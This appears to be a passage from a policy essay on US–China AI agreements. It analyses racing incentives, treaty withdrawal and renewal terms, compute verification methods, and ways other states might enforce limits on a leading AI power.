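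Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if firms can see only each other's released models. A firm that cheats gains a lead equal to the detection delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the agreed speed. If the agreed speed is half of full speed, six months of undetected racing produce a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. Firms cannot sustain the slower pace when danger is low, even if the delay is very short, but they can sustain it with any delay when danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough, which is why Fudenberg and Koh see value in firms revealing their internal progress before release.

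These results are compatible because knowing how close a rival is can encourage a race, while knowing that the rival is keeping its promise makes restraint safer. An agreement could separate these two kinds of information to some extent. For example, an inspector might confirm that a training run stayed below the limit without reporting how good the resulting model was.

Better monitoring can still backfire if the parties have to stop one at a time. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms in that position, each unsure whether the other would ever stop. In the model, if trust is low, neither firm stops and disaster is certain. If trust is moderate, quicker detection can at first make stopping less likely, because each firm loses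 less by waiting to see the other stop first. A treaty that made everyone stop on the same day would remove some of the reason to wait.

### Agreements that must enforce themselves

No court or world government can force a powerful state to keep a treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what states can achieve through agreements that must hold without outside enforcement.

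Suppose that a country loses 10 by restraining itself, and that its restraint gives every country, including itself and those outside the agreement, a benefit of 6. One country acting alone would have a net loss of 4, but two would each gain 2, since each would receive 12 and lose 10. If either left, the other would stop too, and the one that left would lose its gain, so both have a reason to stay. A third country would stay out, because it would receive 12 outside the agreement and a net 8 inside it.

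If the benefit were 0.6 instead of 6, restraint would be worthwhile only with at least 17 countries, and with 17 each would gain only 0.2. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises Barrett as predicting that agreements will be either "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow". FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had only four members, as an early success. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998), the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation varies with the problem and is sometimes fewer than three.

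Barrett's logic is fairly encouraging for AI as long as only two states can train frontier models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers any agreement unworkable unless both the United States and China join, and by this logic each might be able to keep the other in. The difficulty would come from other countries that benefit from their restraint and then build frontier models themselves. The number of companies also matters. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number, the firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

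*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) points out that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. Canada escaped Kyoto's penalty by withdrawing. In the cheating example above, a penalty of 0.1 has no effect on a state that can withdraw before anyone imposes it.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins may be a greater obstacle to agreement than uncertainty about how bad it would be. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds that countries can easily coordinate to stay below a known threshold for catastrophe if avoiding it is worth much more than it costs. If the threshold is unknown, coordination normally collapses, because each country can hope that emitting a little more will do no harm. This result is discouraging for AI agreements, because nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become catastrophic.

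Governments could choose their own stopping point. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and slowing specified work when they appear. The two countries would then have a definite point at which to stop, but they would not know whether it was in the right place, and a state that thought it too cautious would still be tempted to go past it.

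### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

The participation model also shows why an agreement is easier to reach early. Suppose two states don't know which of them will lead, and each puts its chance of winning at 50%. If the race has a 20% chance of disaster, it is worth 0.4 to each state. An agreement to share the prize equally, with a 5% chance of disaster, is worth 0.475 to each, so both sign. If one state then learns that its chance of winning is 80%, the race becomes worth 0.64 to it, and it would no longer accept those terms.

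The United States already knew in 1943 that it would be the main creditor after the war, so it was probably too late for a bargain that relied on countries not knowing whether they would be creditors or debtors. The Windfall Clause similarly depends on firms committing before they know which of them will earn windfall profits.

But signing early has two weaknesses. The state that turns out to be ahead will want to leave, so an early agreement needs to be harder to leave than a late one. Governments may also not yet take the danger seriously. If both states in the example thought the race had only a 6% chance of disaster, racing would be worth 0.47 to each, and the agreement would hardly be worth negotiating. The best time to sign is probably after governments have become worried but before either is sure of winning.

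The present may be such a time, since China is only months behind and neither country can be sure of staying ahead. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, adds that frontier AI still involves only about two dozen organisations in the two countries, and that rules will be harder to apply as powerful open-weight models spread. The small number of organisations is a good reason to negotiate soon but a weaker reason to expect success, because a few very powerful companies can also resist rules effectively.

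### Leaving lawfully

If a treaty allows withdrawal, a state that wants to stop complying can leave instead of cheating. Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight treaties and treaty families, including those on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The exit terms mostly deal with a member that wants to leave while the problem remains.

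The notice a state must give before leaving an arms treaty varies widely. New START and the Biological Weapons Convention required three months, the 1991 START treaty required six, and the treaty that bans nuclear weapons requires 12. A state cannot complete its withdrawal from the nuclear ban while it is in an armed conflict. The arms treaties typically let a member leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but the member judges for itself whether they have.

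The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is perhaps the most worrying precedent for an AI agreement. It limited existing and future defences against nuclear missiles, and it had no end date. The United States left in 2002, saying that the treaty hindered its defence against terrorists and hostile smaller states. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia could do little to punish the withdrawal. No member has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but a state that can cheat in secret does not need to withdraw, and Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had broken the convention.

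A state can sometimes withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if all the parties consent, if they intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state may also invoke a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely example for AI would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

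Finke also bases the recommended four months' notice on that possibility. In the scenario, an outside country that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but one company completed a frontier facility in about four. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of even a builder that fast. About 28% of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

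The estimate is cautious, because the newcomer would still have to train a model after finishing the building. But construction could become faster, and Finke assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's build-up. Without such an outsider, Finke would include no right to withdraw.

A notice period also protects the members who stay. If a leading state announces that it will leave, it remains under the limit for four months, while the follower can reserve chips, prepare data and plan a larger run of its own. Both could then start on the same day. An open exit therefore gives the leader a much smaller head start than secret cheating, unless the leader prepared before giving notice. An exit clause might also help persuade a leader to sign, since a state that can leave lawfully risks less by joining.

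### When to relax the limits

An agreement that limits training compute also needs a way to raise the limit if AI becomes safer. Finke judges possible conditions for raising it by whether they track the real danger, whether members can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

A fixed end date is easy to verify but is not tied to safety. Companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the final year stockpiling chips and data for a sudden surge. Game theory also suggests that an end date known to both sides encourages cheating. Neither side can punish cheating in the last round, so both have reason to cheat then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, because the parties would still have future cooperation to protect.

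Other conditions for ending the limit depend more directly on the danger but are easier to dispute. A council of experts could decide when development was safe enough, but governments might weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently from the council. Members could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose, and a quiet period under the limit would not prove that AI was safe without it. Members could also wait until they had created a joint global AI project, but any state whose membership was essential could then keep the limit in place by refusing to join.

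Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The limit could therefore take effect before anyone knows how to define safety.

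Under a fixed ceiling lasting five years, a follower a year or two behind in compute would probably catch up long before the end, so the leader would want the ceiling relaxed early and the follower would want it relaxed late. This would make the rule for extending the agreement important. If an extension needed everyone's consent, either state could end the limit by refusing, and the state best prepared for a new race would have the most reason to refuse.

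## What could enforce a duty on a leader?

A treaty can allow its members to punish a state that breaks it, but this is difficult when the offender is a leading state, because the others may need its help to punish anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists possible responses to a serious violation, including sanctions, export controls, and the withdrawal of security guarantees or shared AI benefits. The United States could use any of these against almost any country, but hardly any country could use them against the United States. The places with the most leverage over its AI companies, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, depend on American military protection. The UN Security Council is little help, because the United States and China can both veto its decisions.

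Detection and punishment can also fail separately. Inspectors might catch a violation by a leader that nobody dares to punish, or governments might agree on a severe penalty but never discover the violation.

### What inspectors could see

Baker and colleagues consider rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months. Under their scheme, companies and states would declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared work was genuine and followed the rules, and that nobody was running undeclared work in a known or hidden data centre. In principle, each of six layers of verification could do all of this on its own.

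| Layer | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code, data and models that a chip runs | Almost anything, if the owner defeats the security | No |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that does not fit the declared work | Encrypted data, and traffic the tap cannot reach | No; the best versions need redesigned hardware |
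| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Chips doing more work than their owner declared | Violations smaller than the margin of error | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | Projects with a few loyal staff | Largely |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Employees who lie well | Largely |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, plans and messages | Whatever the other state hides successfully | Yes |

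Inspectors combine power sensors with spot checks, in which they rerun random pieces of the declared training on machines they trust to see whether they get roughly the same results. They then compare the computing power the declared work needed with the amount the chips seem to have used, based on the sensor readings. If a company declares work that needs 60% of a cluster's capacity, but the chips seem to have run at 90%, a third of the chips' work is unexplained. A violation of 2% or 3% might go undetected.

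Security features inside the chips would be more precise, but the country under suspicion owns the chips and could tamper with them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If the United States were the suspect, Chinese inspectors would also have to rely on American equipment to detect cheating, because American companies design most of the chips. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive too. Four million new Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

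The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential witnesses. But Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people involved. Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States than in China, where informers face much greater danger. Followers would have to rely partly on the leaders' spies. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could trust the United States and China to watch each other, since each has an interest in catching the other. This would fail if the two leaders preferred to ignore each other's violations.

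These checks would require a leader to declare its model weights, training code, and training and usage data, which is nearly everything a rival would want to steal. Baker and colleagues propose that the material go only to secure computers, which the inspecting side would supply and guard while the developer controlled what information left the building. The computers would run the tests and release a very short result, such as pass or fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a related method with Anthropic, using security features in existing chips to keep the tests confidential, but a pilot between rivals would be much harder than this one between friendly parties.

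### Progress in 2026

Researchers have since worked on individual parts of this system. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks declared work against the electric current that chips draw. The related data include recordings from Nvidia H200s running training hidden inside work declared as serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checks. The design is not meant to find undeclared clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using a chip's own security features to prove what it ran still needs research.

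Audits of cloud companies may be closer to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking billing records and usage logs to work out how much computing power each customer has received:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses them at 40% of their peak speed gets about 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI treaty draft. If it splits the work between two cloud companies, each sees only half, so the companies would have to share their records.

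Hidden chips are the hardest problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI searched public sources for large data centres and located those holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions had no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

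A hidden site of that size could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, but it would need about four years to match the run that produced Grok 4. Inspectors could therefore enforce a ceiling near the frontier much more easily than a very low one, at least until better methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. A leader's large stock of chips also makes a hidden site easier to fill. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI chips, losing track of one in a thousand of those chips would be enough.

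Inspectors would also have to work faster as a pause went on. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan supposes that a follower starts six months behind a leader that has stopped. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need less than six, because its computing power would have kept growing. Under Gan's assumptions, both countries can sustain the pause for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest a penalty that takes a year to hurt would often come too late.

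### Threatening to hold China back

If one leader cheats, the other can resume its own development without needing allies or a vote. That threat would probably do more than any formal penalty to keep the United States and China to an agreement. But a state without frontier developers cannot make the same threat, and it would suffer from the renewed race along with everyone else.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose using economic pressure as well. They argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it would be left permanently in second place. The United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Computing power is the obvious thing to throttle, since American companies design the best chips and American law already limits who can buy or rent them. China would then have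 to weigh the agreement against falling further behind.

They are probably right about second place. Like Japan under its naval ratio, China would have good reason to reject proportional limits and demand a fixed ceiling instead.

But throttling would also change what the United States was willing to accept. In the model from the previous section, a race with a 20% chance of disaster is worth 0.32 to China if the United States has a 60% chance of winning. If throttling raises the American chance to 80%, the race is worth only 0.16 to China, which should then accept a worse deal. But the race's value to the United States rises from 0.48 to 0.64, which is more than the 0.57 it would get from an agreement giving it 60% of the prize. The United States therefore has less reason to offer terms that let China catch up as throttling becomes more effective.

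The United States would also have to convince China that it would stop restricting chip sales once China complied. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* points out that China knows it could lose access to American chips at any time, so relaxing the controls temporarily does not change its plans to make its own. The paper still expects strict controls to slow Chinese AI. Chip controls may therefore be quite good at holding China back but poor at getting it to agree.

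Recent reports support both halves of that judgment. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) cites experts who say that tighter American rules are reducing China's access to chips in the short term and giving it another reason to develop its own. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, mentions an American report that such measures could widen the gap between the two countries' models through 2027. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) is more critical, arguing that important technology still leaks to China while the controls discourage American companies from investing.

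*Recursive Self-Denial*, which Rhodium Group published in December 2026, describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly. Rhodium thinks a middle path is more likely. If the government relaxes a control in return for minerals or farm purchases, it can no longer offer that concession for an AI agreement.

### Whether others could hold the United States back

China has already used similar pressure on the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets that contain them, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. That July the United States decided to allow H20 sales to China, which Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls a sharp break from earlier policy. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to a deal over magnets. China also held back from buying American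 soybeans that year, and ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* quotes a report that farmers were losing billions of dollars in sales.

*Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) describes American chip controls and Chinese mineral controls as parts of the same contest. That contest has continued this autumn. The September Xi-Trump summit extended the two countries' trade truce by only two months, according to García Herrero (2026) in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. In October China restricted exports of 23 AI technologies, including advanced large models and agents, as Chan (2026) reported in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. After the American rule of 16 November on chips and remote computing, China promised any necessary countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead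 of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

China can evidently hurt the United States enough to win concessions. So far it has used this power to get better trade terms and access to technology, not to make the United States accept limits on its own AI.

Other countries have leverage through the chip supply chain. Much of the table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how few companies make the essential parts.

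| What a state could withhold | Who controls it | Which leader it could hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML in the Netherlands | Mainly the United States, since China already cannot buy them | The machines contain essential American parts |
| Chip fabrication and advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC in Taiwan | Mainly the United States | Taiwan needs American customers and protection |
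| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron in the United States | Both | Micron could meet some American demand |
| AI chip designs | Mostly American companies | China | Smuggling and Chinese substitutes |
| Rare earths and magnets | Mostly China | The United States and its suppliers | Stockpiles and new mines elsewhere |
| Customers | The United States, the EU and China | Both | Each market's own companies would face retaliation |

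Withholding chipmaking machines or chips would slow a leader's growth more than its current work. If ASML and TSMC stopped supplying American companies tomorrow, the chips already in American data centres would keep running, and the United States would still have more of them than any other country. The suppliers would immediately lose their best customers. A speaker on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China, similarly called a possible Chinese threat to stop buying TSMC's chips "a very empty threat" that would cause more pain.

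### Penalties that start by themselves

A treaty could avoid some of this hesitation by making penalties automatic. Keynes's charge on creditors would have been easy to collect because the Clearing Union kept the accounts. An AI agreement could make its penalties similarly easy to collect if each leader paid a deposit to a neutral institution and lost it after a confirmed violation. Refusing to admit inspectors could also count as a violation. Canada escaped Kyoto's penalty by withdrawing, but a leader could not do the same if the institution kept the deposit for several years after a withdrawal. The deposit would have to be very large, because even $50 billion is less than a tenth of what the largest American technology companies expect to spend on compute clusters this year.

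The World Trade Organization's rules show that a nearly automatic penalty can work against a leading state. Since 1995 a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. In 2003 the European Union won a case against American steel tariffs and threatened duties on $2.2 billion of American exports. President Bush removed the tariffs within weeks.

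The United States later got around the system by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges. Since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few judges to hear a case, so a state that loses can stall the ruling by appealing. An AI agreement would have the same weakness, because some body has to certify a violation before any automatic penalty can begin. A leader could refuse to fund that body, block its appointments or deny its staff visas.

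### Charging those who stay outside

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" in 2015. Members would cut their emissions and put the same modest tariff on all imports from countries that stayed out. In Nordhaus's model, countries cut emissions very little without a penalty, but small tariffs could sustain a large club whose members made substantial cuts. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures had similarly penalized countries that stayed out.

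A tariff that would persuade most countries to join might not persuade an AI leader. The United States exports roughly $2 trillion of goods a year. If every other country charged a 3% tariff on them, the total would be about $60 billion, and foreign buyers would bear part of that. The United States might well pay this to keep the chance of building far more capable AI first. A club could charge a much higher tariff, but that would do more damage to its members' own trade.

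The leader could also retaliate against the members. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. The rules let members collect extra tax from a company if its home country taxed it too lightly. In 2025 Congress drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did this to American companies. That June, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American-owned groups, and Congress dropped its plan.

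A club could withhold AI technology instead of raising tariffs, but without the United States or China it would have few frontier models and little computing power to withhold. Belfield's chip agreement could put real pressure on outsiders because the United States would be a member.

### Peer review and public lists

Shlomit Wagman, a former anti-money-laundering official, has proposed a different model, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The FATF, which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members review one another's laws and how well they work. It can put a country with serious failings on a public "grey list" until the country corrects them, and a few countries are on a harsher blacklist.

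The grey list requires no sanctions, but banks check transactions with listed countries more carefully, which makes business slower and more expensive. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that a listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Fairly large economies, including Turkey and South Africa, have changed their rules to get off the list.

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, suggests starting with shared AI rules on a few severe risks. Panels of experts from governments and companies would judge whether states and developers met them. Those that did would gain market access and cooperation, and the rest would face rising costs. Wagman thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential, but that only a broader group such as the G20 could make restraint last.

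This system could start without a long treaty negotiation, and it would probably work well on middle-sized countries, but it is much less promising against the United States. In 2016 FATF's reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on revealing who really owns a company, but FATF did not put it on the grey list. Banks take a listing seriously largely because they need access to dollars and the American financial system. The equivalent pressure in AI would come from chip suppliers and cloud companies, which are also mostly American. An expert panel could embarrass the United States, but few companies would stop doing business with it as a result.

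### A shared switch

Governments could build the penalty into the chips. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a signed licence confirming that their owner is following the rules. If the licences stopped, a hidden data centre would soon become useless. Each licence could require approval from several parties, so no single government could shut down another's computers.

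Suppose the United States, China and a neutral agency each hold a key. If a licence needs all three keys, China can stop every American AI chip, including those in hospitals, by withholding its key. If it needs only one, the United States can approve its own violations. Requiring any two is better, but the neutral agency then decides every dispute, and both countries will try to control it.

A leader also physically holds its chips, so it could break the lock or use new or older chips without one. Even if nobody could defeat the technology, a government would hesitate to give foreigners such control over its economy and armed forces. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI against them. It warns that some commitments might help adversaries coerce the United States. It also considers writing respect for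 other states' sovereignty into the instructions that guide an AI model's behaviour, but notes that current training methods do not always make models follow their instructions.

Baker and colleagues mention a milder version in which the other parties can see each licence but cannot refuse it. A leader would be far more likely to accept this version, but it would be a way to detect violations, not to punish them.

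### Middle powers acting together

The Netherlands and Taiwan could each slow American AI on their own, because no other supplier can replace ASML or TSMC. A coalition would help mainly by spreading American retaliation across its members. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan promised to restrict supplies together after a confirmed violation, the United States could not easily single one of them out.

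Their dependence on the United States makes this promise hard to believe. Abecassis and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100 chips and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. Many middle powers therefore rent American computing power and use American models, and they also rely on American forces. The joint frontier model that Abecassis and colleagues propose would give these countries something to bargain with, but building it would take years.

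Middle powers have trouble standing up to China too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they would have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, concludes that middle powers cannot enforce a pause, but can draft standards that the two leaders would be reluctant to propose to each other. It recommends rules that benefit a country whether or not its rivals follow them, such as human control over lethal force. Such rules need little enforcement, but they leave out the duties that would burden a leader most.

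### Courts at home

A leading state could write its promise into domestic law, so that its own courts would punish companies that broke it and no foreign government would have to act. In the United States, such a law would also be harder to abandon than a president's promise, because repealing it would normally take both houses of Congress and the president's signature.

However, a later government can stop enforcing the law without repealing it. After FATF's criticism, Congress passed a law that made companies report their real owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. President Trump repeatedly ordered officials not to enforce the ban before approving a deal that September.

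Congress could reduce this danger by letting others bring cases. American environmental laws allow ordinary citizens to sue polluters, and an AI law could give the same right to state governments or rival companies. Rivals would have the expertise to notice a violation and a strong motive to report it. These lawsuits would still be slow compared with AI development.

The same approach would do less to reassure the United States about China, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Chinese law could restrain a company that broke an agreement, but not a leadership that had decided to leave it. But Chinese policy may last longer in practice, since the government does not face an election every few years.

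### Permission to retaliate

The scarce currency clause let debtors restrict their purchases from a creditor, but the countries most likely to need it were waiting for American aid. An AI treaty could similarly allow its members to withhold chips or raise tariffs when a leader broke the rules, but many of those members would use the leader's models and rely on its army.

The European Union was willing to threaten the United States over steel because its market was about as large and the dispute was limited. Most followers have no comparable market, and a leader would fight much harder over frontier AI than over steel. Followers would be more likely to act if the penalty began by default and members had to vote to stop it, because no single government would have to start the dispute. But the leader could still privately press each of them to vote to stop the penalty.
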